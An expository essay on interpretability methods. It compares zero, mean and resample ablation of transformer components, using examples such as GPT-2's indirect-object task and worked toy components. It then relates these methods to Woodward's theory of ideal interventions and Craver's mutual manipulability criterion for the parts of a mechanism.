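# Zero, mean and resample ablation compared with ideal interventions

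## Networks, circuits and the practice of knocking out components

In neural network research, ablation means overwriting the output of one part of a network while the network runs, to remove that part's contribution. If the network then stops doing something it did before, researchers take this as evidence that the part belongs to the mechanism behind the behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares ablation with removing a gene, or with stimulating or silencing a small area of the brain. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that applies ablation to networks, looks for what philosophers of science call mechanistic explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes these as accounts of how a phenomenon arises from organised causal interactions among parts.

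Networks are much easier to experiment on than brains in that a researcher can read every intermediate number, set any of them to any value and repeat the run exactly. But a component that has been knocked out still has to output something, and the researcher has to choose what. It can be zeros, the component's average output, or its output on some other text.

### The transformer as a running sum

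Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Interpretability researchers mostly describe the computation in between as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) do in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a vector (a list of numbers, several hundred long in a small model) that starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer in turn adds to this vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream.

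Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token's vector separately. A head or block reads the stream, computes a vector of its own and adds it back in. What the network has at the end is therefore a plain sum:

final stream = token encoding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

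A component is any part a researcher can overwrite separately, such as a head, an MLP block or a single neuron inside a block. Its activation is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads.

Normalisation complicates the sum. Before a component reads the stream, the network subtracts the vector's mean from every entry, divides by the vector's overall size and applies a learned linear transformation. It normalises the stream once more before computing the logits. Because the divisor depends on everything in the stream, a change in one component's output also changes the scale at which later components read all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations for simplicity, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin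 and colleagues, 2026) still does the same, but the network still applies it during an actual ablation.

Researchers usually draw a transformer as a graph based on this sum, with a node for each component, one for the input and one for the output. An edge runs from one node to another when the second reads what the first has written. A component's output stays in the stream unless something later cancels it, so a head in layer 9 reads layer 1's output as directly as layer 8's, and edges join components many layers apart. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. That figure treats each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws on, and the values determine what it carries over.

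Researchers can ablate nodes or edges. Overwriting a node changes what every later component reads, whereas overwriting an edge changes only what one component receives from one source. Other components that read from the source still get its real output.

### Mary, John and the flowers

The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". John appears again as the giver, so the receiver should be Mary. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Chen and colleagues report that it is still the most widely used task for finding circuits, and that GPT-2 is the only model all the earlier methods have in common. The model is tiny and long obsolete, but results on it can be compared across papers.

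Wang and colleagues measure performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this type, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so a value of 3.56 means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the measure suits the question of how the network chooses between two names but misses whatever made the network expect a name there at all.

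To find out what the choice depends on, researchers compare the original text, called the clean prompt, with a corrupted prompt that lacks the feature of interest. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the corrupted prompt "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This prompt has the same grammar, store and flowers as the clean one, and a name is still a plausible continuation. But no name occurs twice, so neither Gary nor Nora is the right answer.

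Other corruptions identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list several for this task in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If John and Mary keep their places in the first clause but Mary becomes the giver, only the receiver changes. Using three new names changes nearly everything relevant to the task. Comparing two prompts can only identify components that deal with the difference between them. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that handle the person but misses any that register that the answer is a country.

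### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour. The rest of the network is the circuit's complement. According to Conmy and colleagues, researchers usually find a circuit by picking a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of performance, deciding how finely to divide the network, and then repeatedly overwriting parts of it and discarding those that make little difference to performance.

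Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI contains 26 of the 144 heads, most of them active only at particular words in the sentence. At the core of their account, some heads detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before. Other heads bring that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary", into the output. The experiments covered only attention heads, and the MLP blocks ran as usual.

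Ablation can test such a proposal from two sides.

A necessity test ablates one or more components on the clean prompt and checks whether the behaviour degrades. A sufficiency test ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour persists. Miller and colleagues write the second test in the notation of causal inference, as the network's output given do(a = ã) for every activation a outside the circuit, where "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets and ã is the value that replaces a.

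Whether corrupting a component breaks a behaviour does not determine whether restoring that component in a corrupted run recovers it. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with toy circuits in which a component C depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not recover it. If either one is enough for C, restoring either recovers the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no visible effect, so a researcher who ablates components one at a time will conclude that neither A nor B matters.

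When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. Similarly, knocking out any single MLP block after the first layer left performance good, but knocking out all of those blocks destroyed it. If knocking out a component has little effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the component does nothing in the intact network.

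Researchers score the sufficiency test as faithfulness, meaning how closely the network's behaviour is preserved when the complement is ablated. For IOI the usual score is the percentage of the logit difference recovered:

faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference with the complement ablated) ÷ (logit difference of the intact network)

In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, the intact network scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, which is 3.10, or 87% of the intact score. The odds favouring the correct name drop from about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1. A score of 100% means that the ablated network separates the two names as strongly as the intact one. A score above 100% means that it separates them more strongly, which is also a departure from the original behaviour, and a negative score means that it assigns the wrong name a higher probability. These scores also depend on the method of ablation.

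Even a perfect faithfulness score would not show that the circuit is the only one that could achieve it. Wang and colleagues noted that if a network ran two identical circuits in parallel, either would count as faithful, though each would leave out the other. They therefore also tested for completeness, which requires the circuit and the network to behave alike when the same further components are removed from both. Their circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. It did badly when they removed sets chosen to expose a mismatch, the worst of which produced a gap of 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference.

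More recent results make the problem look general. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits that overlap as little as possible, replacing everything outside each circuit with zeros. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, share only 96, and each on its own ranks the correct name first on every prompt. But when they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the network, including more than nine tenths of the second circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Part of the drop may come from losing the 96 shared edges, and part from the rest of the network, which was switched off when the second circuit ran alone.

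In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a different family of models. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but further tests found no reliable evidence that they computed anything different. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw what seems the right conclusion, that a change in behaviour after ablating a circuit establishes an effect of that particular ablation on the prompts tested, but does not yet establish that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

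Philosophers of science call the underlying question one of constitutive relevance, the relation a part bears to a phenomenon when it belongs to the mechanism responsible for it. The escapement and the maker's engraving are both parts of a clock, but only the escapement helps it keep time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes how to separate relevant components from irrelevant parts as an open puzzle. The best-known proposal, by the philosopher Carl Craver, relies on idealised interventions, and it is far from obvious whether ablations qualify.

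### Something must fill the gap

The effect of knocking out a component depends partly on the value that replaces its activation, because later components still read a sum that includes that value. A zero adds nothing to the sum, but training fitted the later components to sums in which the missing term was present. Suppose that a head adds almost the same vector on every prompt, with a small variation that depends on the names. Zeroing the head removes both the constant part and the variation, so if the output then goes wrong, the result doesn't show which loss was responsible. Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary value, suspect that later components rely on the average activation, and report that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used averages taken from sentences with three different names. An average keeps the constant part, as does an activation copied from a corrupted prompt,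 but each is still a particular vector that later components will process. A drop in the logit difference may thus come from losing the component's own activation, from the replacement, or from both. High scores also depend on the replacements, so their figure of 87% describes the 26 heads only when the activations around them are replaced with those averages.

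## What zero, mean and resample ablation put in a component's place

Zero, mean and resample ablation are the three methods in common use, according to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define them in a common notation. Let a(x) be the component's activation on input x. Let M(x; v) be the network's output on x when a researcher overwrites that activation with the value v and leaves everything else to run as usual. The intact network is then M(x; a(x)), and the ablations are:

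- zero ablation: M(x; 0)
- mean ablation: M(x; ā), where ā is the average of a(x′) over many inputs x′
- resample ablation with a random donor: M(x; a(x′)), where the researcher draws the input x′ without regard to x
- resample ablation with a paired donor: M(x; a(π(x))), where π(x) is a prompt made from x by changing particular words

The inputs that supply the average or the donors form the reference distribution.

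*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average over the reference distribution and δ(x) is this input's deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only δ(x). In the same terms, a random donor keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with δ(x′), the deviation of another prompt. A paired donor does the same, but its prompt is nearly identical to the original, so whatever depends only on their shared words (such as the store and the flowers) mostly stays the same.

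### Zeros

Researchers zeroed parts of networks long before large language models existed, usually to make the networks smaller. In the late 1980s Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to trim units that a small network could do without. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To express "without", they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, which is 1 in the ordinary network and 0 when the unit has no influence on the rest. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did the same with attention heads, giving each head a mask ξ that is either 1 or 0:

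attention output = ξ₁ · head₁(x) + ξ₂ · head₂(x) + …

Zeroing the 96 attention heads in a translation model's encoder one at a time made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only eight heads. Removing four of those eight improved the translations.

Zero is the right value for this purpose. Deleting a head removes its output from the sum, so zero ablation reproduces the smaller network. Michel and colleagues went on to delete half the heads of BERT, an early language model from Google, which made it run up to 17.5% faster.

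An interpretability researcher instead wants to know what the head contributes to a network that still has it. Zero has no special meaning for that question, as Heimersheim and Nanda remark. Mozer and Smolensky had already noted that a bias (a fixed number added to the input of the next layer) could replace a unit whose activity is more or less constant. They offered this as a reason not to judge units by the size of their outgoing weights. But their own measure has the same weakness, since zeroing such a unit without adding the bias can still raise the error.

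Zeroing a component also requires a choice about how much of the rest of the network can change in response. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports two versions of the ablation, applied to heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In the full version, the researchers replaced a head's output with zeros and let everything downstream recompute. In the other version, they first ran the network intact and saved its attention patterns, the record of which tokens each head draws on. They then ran it again with the head zeroed and forced all heads to use the saved patterns. Later heads therefore drew on the same tokens as in the intact run, and only the content they picked up there could change, so this version leaves out any effect the zeroed head has by redirecting their attention.

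Zero ablation is still in regular use. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied it to circuits for six tasks in models of two to four billion parameters, writing the operation as do(S ← 0) for a set of components S. Zeroing any large set of components does some damage, so they controlled for this by comparing each circuit with a random set of the same size and type. This comparison can't distinguish a circuit component that carries task information from one that supplies an unusually important constant, but their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

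*Thinking Sparks!* also uses zero ablation, because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary experiments. This reason is more debatable, since the bigger differences under zero ablation may come from losing μ and so don't necessarily make it the better measure. The study therefore takes a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on those heads under complete removal.

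### Averages and the reference distribution

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used mean ablation on image classifiers built from filters, each of which responds to a pattern wherever it appears in an image. They fixed a filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. They explain that this stops information from flowing through the filter but preserves the layer's average signal, which setting the output to zero would not do. Still, in Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters before its output layer, ablating the ten filters they ranked highest cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Ablating the top 20 cut it to 8%, whereas ablating 20 random filters made no difference.

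Fixing a unit at its mean can hurt performance more than fixing it at zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, so they used zero throughout. They do not settle why, but the type of unit may explain it. Their networks set negative unit outputs to zero, so zero was a value the units could take quite often. A unit that is inactive on most images and very active on a few may hardly ever take its mean value. Heads and MLP blocks in a transformer write vectors into the residual stream with no such function applied to them, so there is less reason to expect zero to be an ordinary value there.

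Mean ablation preserves whatever part of a component's output is constant across the averaged inputs, which is why Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. Every ordinary prompt in the indirect object task contains a repeated name. Suppose a head outputs one signal for which name it has seen and another for whether a name has occurred twice. Averaging over ordinary prompts would average out the names but keep the repetition signal, so the ablated head would still pass useful information about the task to later components. The average over three-name sentences lacks that signal, but it still contains whatever the head contributes to grammar or to the expectation that a name comes next.

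They also had to decide which activations to average together, because a head outputs a separate vector at every token. Their prompts came from 15 sentence templates, and the word at a given position might be a verb in one template and a name in another, so they averaged separately for each token position in each template. For example, they replaced a head's output at the final word with its average output at the final word of prompts from the same template.

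A researcher can also average over all positions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes an experiment on the same task that averages each head's output over every token of 96 prompts. The ablated head then outputs the same vector at every position, which removes whatever distinguishes one position from another, including the grammatical information that Wang and colleagues wanted to keep. The 96 prompts are ordinary ones with a repeated name, so the average still contains the signal for repetition, diluted by the tokens where it is absent. The two experiments therefore remove different information, even though both mean-ablate heads in GPT-2 small on the same task.

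### Activations from another prompt

The argument for random donors comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about networks that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022. Redwood Research argue that when someone says a module "doesn't matter" for some behaviour, the sensible reading is that the behaviour may depend on the module having its usual sort of activations, but not on which activations go with which input. A stronger reading, that nothing uses the activations at all, could be tested by replacing them with enormous numbers, but in practice that would wreck the network, and hardly anyone means to claim this much. A random donor tests the sensible reading directly, because over many draws the module outputs its normal activations as often as usual, but with no connection to the prompt.

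Zero and mean ablation, on this view, test a slightly different network from the one under study. Redwood Research lists three problems with this. The replacement can take the network off its usual distribution of activations in an unprincipled way, it can have unpredictable effects on measured performance, and it removes variation that the network may rely on. As an example of the second problem, a network that estimates house prices might guess high whenever one module's output is exactly at its average, a value it never takes in normal use. Mean ablation would then seem to improve estimates for houses that the intact network undervalues and worsen them for houses that it overvalues, but neither effect would show what the module normally does.

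The argument is convincing if "matters" means "carries information about the input that the behaviour uses". It doesn't cover a component that only supplies a constant. A random donor supplies the same constant, so the test will classify the component as unimportant no matter how badly the network would perform without it.

Causal scrubbing sometimes draws donors from only part of the reference distribution. Redwood Research illustrate this with a small network that receives several numbers, and a hypothesis that one component checks whether the first number is greater than 3. If so, its activation on an input starting with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on an input starting with 8, whatever the other numbers are. The method swaps in activations from inputs that agree on whether the first number is greater than 3, then checks that performance is preserved. Components that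 the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive activations from any input, though those that feed into the same later component share a donor. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation.

Paired donors have a separate origin in the statistics of medical trials. A drug may affect patients directly, but it may also give them headaches, and the aspirin they take for those may affect the outcome too. Mediation analysis asks how much of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treat neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin. In their example, a language model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and with "he" 3.1% of the time. If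 "man" replaces "nurse", the figures become 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of this shift passes through one neuron, they keep the sentence about the nurse and set only that neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about the man.

A paired donor tests only what differs between the two prompts, as with the prompts about Merkel and Biden. Zeroing is less selective. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zeroing a component on the prompt "The Colosseum is in" shows an effect if the component matters for the language, the landmark or the fact that the text states a location. Using "The Louvre is in" as the donor prompt tests only the landmark, because nothing else changes.

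Even for the indirect object task, researchers pair sentences in different ways, with different consequences. When Wang and colleagues traced individual connections, they paired each sentence with a three-name version, which has no right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, instead made Mary the giver, so the donor's right answer is "John".

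By 2024, circuit researchers usually took replacement values from another prompt, the donor. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies, and six did this. Only Wang and colleagues' evaluation used averages. No two of the seven followed exactly the same procedure.

Researchers can also use Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve. In the version Zhang and Nanda examine, the researcher adds noise to the encodings of the key words, scaled to three times the standard deviation of token encodings, and uses the noisy sentence as the corrupted prompt. This avoids writing a second prompt, but the result isn't a sentence the network could receive, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that it breaks the network's internal mechanisms. Redwood Research adds that noise may have no effect if the activation is much larger than the noise.

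### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson classify these methods by whether the replacement can carry information about the current input x. They call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of x, and partial if it may depend on x. Zero, a fixed average and a random donor's activation are all total, because someone who saw only the replacement would learn nothing about the prompt. A paired donor makes the ablation partial, since π(x) shares most of its words with x. Adding noise to an activation is also partial, because the result still depends on the original value.

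Under a strict reading of the definition, both mean and resample ablation can be partial. Wang and colleagues' mean ablation is partial because the average they substitute depends on which of the 15 templates the prompt came from. Causal scrubbing is partial when it restricts donors to inputs that agree with the original on some feature. In both cases the researchers preserve this information on purpose.

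For Li and Janson, partial ablation has a drawback when the aim is to measure everything a component contributes to a task. A paired donor may contain information about x that helps with the task, which makes the component look less important than it is. Pairs are also hard to find. The two prompts usually have to match token for token except at a few positions, somebody has to decide which words carry the relevant information, and some tasks may have no suitable pairs. Most of the circuits studied this way involve simple tasks with fixed sentence patterns, where neither difficulty is serious.

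But a total ablation often removes more information than researchers want to test. A head might signal to later components both that the text is in English and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If a random donor from a mixed collection of texts ruins the answer, the result doesn't show which loss was responsible. Using the Louvre prompt as the donor avoids this ambiguity because it keeps the language the same. So a paired donor is better for tracing one particular piece of information, provided the researcher doesn't report the result as the component's whole contribution.

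### Three toy components

The differences are easiest to see in cases simple enough to work out by hand. Each component below outputs a single number, and the score, which works like a logit difference, is 3 in the intact network.

Component A outputs 4 and 6 equally often, regardless of the right answer. Any value above 2 opens a later gate. The score is 3 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed.

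Component B outputs +1 or −1, again equally often and regardless of the right answer. The score is 3 times the absolute value of the output, so the sign makes no difference.

Component C does carry the answer. The right answer has sign s, which is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. The component outputs s, and the score is 2 · s · (output) + 1, so the intact network scores 2 · s · s + 1 = 3.

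| Component | Intact | Zero | Mean | Random donors (average) | Donor with the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Setting component A to zero closes the gate, and the score collapses. The other methods all keep the gate open and find no effect, because the mean is 5 and every donor supplies 4 or 6. Zero ablation gives the right result for someone who wants to delete the component, since the network fails without it. But it would mislead someone looking for where the network computes the answer, because the component carries no information about the answer. A constant 5 would do its job on every prompt, as with Mozer and Smolensky's unit that a bias could replace.

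Component B catches out mean ablation as well. The average of +1 and −1 is 0, so mean and zero ablation are the same operation here and both bring the score down to 0. The component never outputs 0 in normal use. Any value that it does output gives the full score, which is why resampling correctly finds that its variation tells the rest of the network nothing of use. A researcher who ran zero ablation and then mean ablation as a check would get the same answer twice and might take the second result for confirmation. A constant could replace this component too, but the constant would have to be something like 1, and the mean happens to be a bad choice. (Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that does the least harm.)

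All the methods detect component C, but their estimates of its importance differ. Zero and mean ablation remove the component's contribution of 2, leaving a score of 1 from the rest of the network. A donor with the opposite answer contributes −2, so the score falls by 4, from 3 to −1, and the network now ranks the wrong answer higher. Half of random donors have the same answer as the prompt, giving a score of 3, and half have the opposite answer, giving −1, so the average is 1. This matches mean ablation because the score changes linearly with C's output. The score doesn't change linearly with component B's output, so mean ablation and the average over random donors give different results for B.

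The result for C also depends on the reference distribution. Suppose a researcher tests only prompts whose right answer is positive and takes the average from those same prompts. The mean is then +1, which is what C would have output, so mean ablation leaves the score at 3. Random donors from the same prompts have no effect either. C carries the answer on every prompt, but the experiment can't detect this because the answer never varies. Wang and colleagues avoided the same problem with the repeated name.

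Finally, suppose the researcher counts right answers instead of averaging scores. Zero or mean ablation of C leaves a score of 1 on every balanced prompt, so the network still gets every answer right and C appears not to matter, although it supplies two thirds of the score when intact. The network gets half of the answers right with random donors and none right with opposite-answer donors, even though the rest of the network still favours the correct answer by 1.

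## Woodward's ideal intervention and Craver's use of it for parts of mechanisms

Zeroing toy component A changes the score but resampling it does not, so whether the component matters depends on which kind of experiment is right. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward gives one of the most influential theories in philosophy of science of when changing one thing and watching another shows that the first causes the second. Roughly, a variable X causes another variable Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is an idealised experimental manipulation that changes X so that any change in Y can only come about through the change in X.

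Woodward spells this out by treating the manipulation as a variable too, I, such as the coin toss that decides which patients get a drug. Dijkstra and de Bruin (2016), in *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference*, quote the definition in full. In slightly plainer words, I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if:

1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch for X's other causes: for certain values of I, X stops depending on them and depends only on I.
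3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts along a path bypassing X.

An intervention occurs when the variable I takes a value that causes X to take a definite value. Craver and his critics call a manipulation that meets all four conditions an ideal intervention.

### The barometer and the placebo

Air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, but the reading doesn't affect the storm. Woodward uses this case in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* to show how an experiment can go wrong. An experimenter who lowers the reading by lowering the air pressure may well get a storm, but the change in pressure affects the storm by a path that bypasses the barometer.

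Moving the needle by hand avoids this, since the hand has no effect on the weather. But if the experimenter first looks up the air pressure and sets the needle to match, low settings will still coincide with storms. The manipulation then fails the independence condition, because the settings are correlated with the pressure, which causes storms independently of the needle. Woodward's remedy is to let a randomising device choose the setting. The correlation between readings and storms then disappears, as it should.

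The device also has to override the air pressure, as the switch condition requires. If it only nudges the needle while the mechanism stays connected, the reading will still fall before storms, and someone who compares readings with storms will still find a correlation.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward describes a trial of a drug that does nothing for the disease. Patients who take it still recover more often, because receiving treatment has a placebo effect. The experimenter chose freely who would take the drug, but the treatment affected recovery by a path that bypassed the drug. Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, use a coin toss as an example of an intervention variable that everybody will accept. Assigning patients by coin toss makes treatment independent of how ill they were, but their expectations will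 still differ if they know which group they are in. Giving the other group dummy tablets makes the expectations equal. If the patients throw their tablets away, the coin toss no longer causes anyone to take the drug, so the trial can't test the drug's effect.

Whether an intervention is ideal depends on which effect Y is being tested. Giving people tablets without using placebos as a control is a bad way to test whether the drug cures them, but a good way to test whether swallowing it raises its concentration in the blood.

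Deciding whether a manipulation meets the conditions requires causal knowledge. Woodward denies that this makes the theory viciously circular, because the experimenter needs to know how I relates to X and to Y's other causes, but not whether X causes Y. Baumgartner and Drouet reply that the theory still can't, on its own, justify calling anything an intervention. To show that I causes X, one would need an intervention on I, then an intervention on that intervention, and so on without end. In practice, experimenters stop the regress with knowledge from other sources, which they can disagree about. Baumgartner and Drouet give the example of the dispute between Pasteur and Pouchet over whether life can arise spontaneously. Experimenters heated air, filtered it through cotton or passed it through sulphuric acid to remove any living things. Believers in spontaneous generation could object that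 the same treatment might destroy an inert ingredient from which life arises, in which case a sterile flask would be no evidence about whether life needs living ancestors.

An ideal intervention on X can also leave the outcome unchanged even though X influences it. In one of Woodward's examples, birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis but indirectly lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two influences cancel exactly, intervening on the pill alone will not change the risk. To detect the direct influence, the experimenter has to hold pregnancy fixed with a separate intervention. Zero ablation with saved attention patterns follows the same logic by holding the patterns fixed.

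### Possible interventions and permitted values

The four conditions leave open whether an intervention must be physically possible. On one view, which Woodward associates with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to intervene on X is just to replace the equation that makes X a function of its causes with X = x. The model's other equations stay the same, and it doesn't matter how X could come to have that value.

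On the other view, the intervention has to be possible in some non-trivial sense, though Woodward's own standard is lenient. Any real process that moved the Moon might also disturb the tides directly, for example through the pull of a massive object used to move it. But Newton's theory lets us calculate what the tides would do if only the Moon's pull changed, and for Woodward that is enough to make sense of the claim that the Moon causes them. Turning a raven into a kitten does not meet this standard, because we have no coherent idea of what the change would involve.

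Plugging numbers into an equation isn't enough to show which variable is the cause, a point Woodward credits to Christopher Hitchcock in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*. The equation that links the Moon's pull to the tides can also be used to calculate how the pull would differ if the tides did, but the tides don't cause the Moon's pull. This is less of a problem for neural networks, because software computes them in a fixed order and can carry out Pearl's replacement literally.

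The definition also allows an intervention to set X to a value that X never takes by itself, as long as the value is definite. X counts as a cause of Y if *some* intervention on X changes Y, so a single extreme value can be enough to qualify X as a cause.

More informative than a yes or no is the size of the effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines as a difference between two interventions in the same circumstances B:

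effect of x rather than x′ = (Y under do(X = x) in B) − (Y under do(X = x′) in B)

An effect in this sense is always relative to a pair of values and a set of circumstances. Toy component A normally outputs 4 or 6, and any value above 2 opens the gate. Outputting 4 rather than 6 has an effect of 0 on the score, whereas outputting 4 rather than 0 has an effect of 3. Zero ablation and resample ablation can therefore give different effects for component A and both be correct, because they compare its normal output with different values.

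### Invariance

A causal generalisation may hold for some interventions and fail for others. For example, doubling the weight hung from a spring doubles its extension, up to the point where the spring deforms. The rule is still causal even though it fails for heavier weights. Woodward calls it invariant over a range of interventions, here the lighter weights, and invariance comes in degrees.

The range also depends on background conditions. These are things the outcome depends on that stay the same across the cases compared and that the experimenter intends to leave alone. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, give the example of a burning match, which makes a difference to whether a forest catches fire only if oxygen is present. The match doesn't cause the oxygen to be present. An experimenter who removed the air would find that matches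 have no effect on forests, which is true of forests without air.

This is why Woodward thinks that knowing X causes Y is seldom enough. We also want to know which interventions on X change Y, how they change it, and in what circumstances. An account of a circuit needs the same detail. The claim that name mover heads copy "Mary" into the output might hold for every activation those heads produce on ordinary sentences but fail for a vector of zeros. That failure would limit the range over which the claim holds without refuting it, just as overstretching a spring doesn't refute the rule about light weights.

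### Hard and soft interventions

Interventions that satisfy the switch condition are called hard. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a hard intervention as one that cuts a variable's dependence on its usual causes and lets a new mechanism from outside the system set its value. That mechanism may supply a different value each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines with extending the theory to interventions that impose a probability distribution on X instead of a single value.

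Soft interventions leave the usual causes in place and add an independent source of variation. In Woodward's example, experimenters give people random amounts of money on top of whatever they already receive. Total income still depends on wages, but part of it now varies at random. (To turn this into a hard intervention, the experimenters would have to confiscate the wages as well.)

Baumgartner and Drouet define a soft intervention variable as one that meets every condition except the switch, and note that it can still support a good deal of causal inference. In the nudged barometer example, the readings are still correlated with storms because air pressure still moves the needle, but the random nudges are not correlated with storms. An experimenter who compares the nudges with the weather will correctly conclude that the reading has no effect on it.

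Considering only the switch condition, replacing a component's activation with zeros, a fixed mean or a random donor's activation is a hard intervention, because the component's own input no longer affects what it passes on. Adding Gaussian noise to an activation is a soft intervention.

### Craver's criterion for parts

Woodward's theory is about causes and effects, but a circuit is a claim about which parts make up a mechanism. Carl Craver adapted the theory to parts and wholes in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), and called the result mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it with φ for the activity of a component and ψ for the behaviour of the whole. To establish that the component is constitutively relevant, it is enough that the following all hold:

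- The component is a part of the whole.
- When an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- When an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ₁, φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

Craver counts a part as a component of a mechanism if changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. He counts it as irrelevant if neither condition holds. The maker's engraving on a clock is irrelevant, since filing it off doesn't affect the timekeeping and stopping the clock doesn't affect the engraving. If only one condition holds, Craver leaves open whether the part is a component.

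Craver took the criterion from the practice of neuroscientists, who, according to *Taxonomies of Experiment II* (2009), a summary of the book, use three basic kinds of experiment. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head, can illustrate all of them. Craver and colleagues use a sensory neuron called ALML:

- In an interference experiment, researchers remove or inhibit the neuron, tap the worm's head and see whether it still backs up.
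- In a stimulation experiment, they deliver current to the neuron and see whether the worm backs up.
- In an activation experiment, they tap the head and record from the neuron while the worm backs up.

Interference and stimulation work from the bottom up, by changing a part and watching the whole. Activation works from the top down.

Ablation on a clean prompt is an interference experiment. Copying a component's activation from a clean run into a corrupted one, to see whether the right answer returns, is the closest equivalent to a stimulation experiment. Comparing a head's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, without overwriting anything, resembles an activation experiment.

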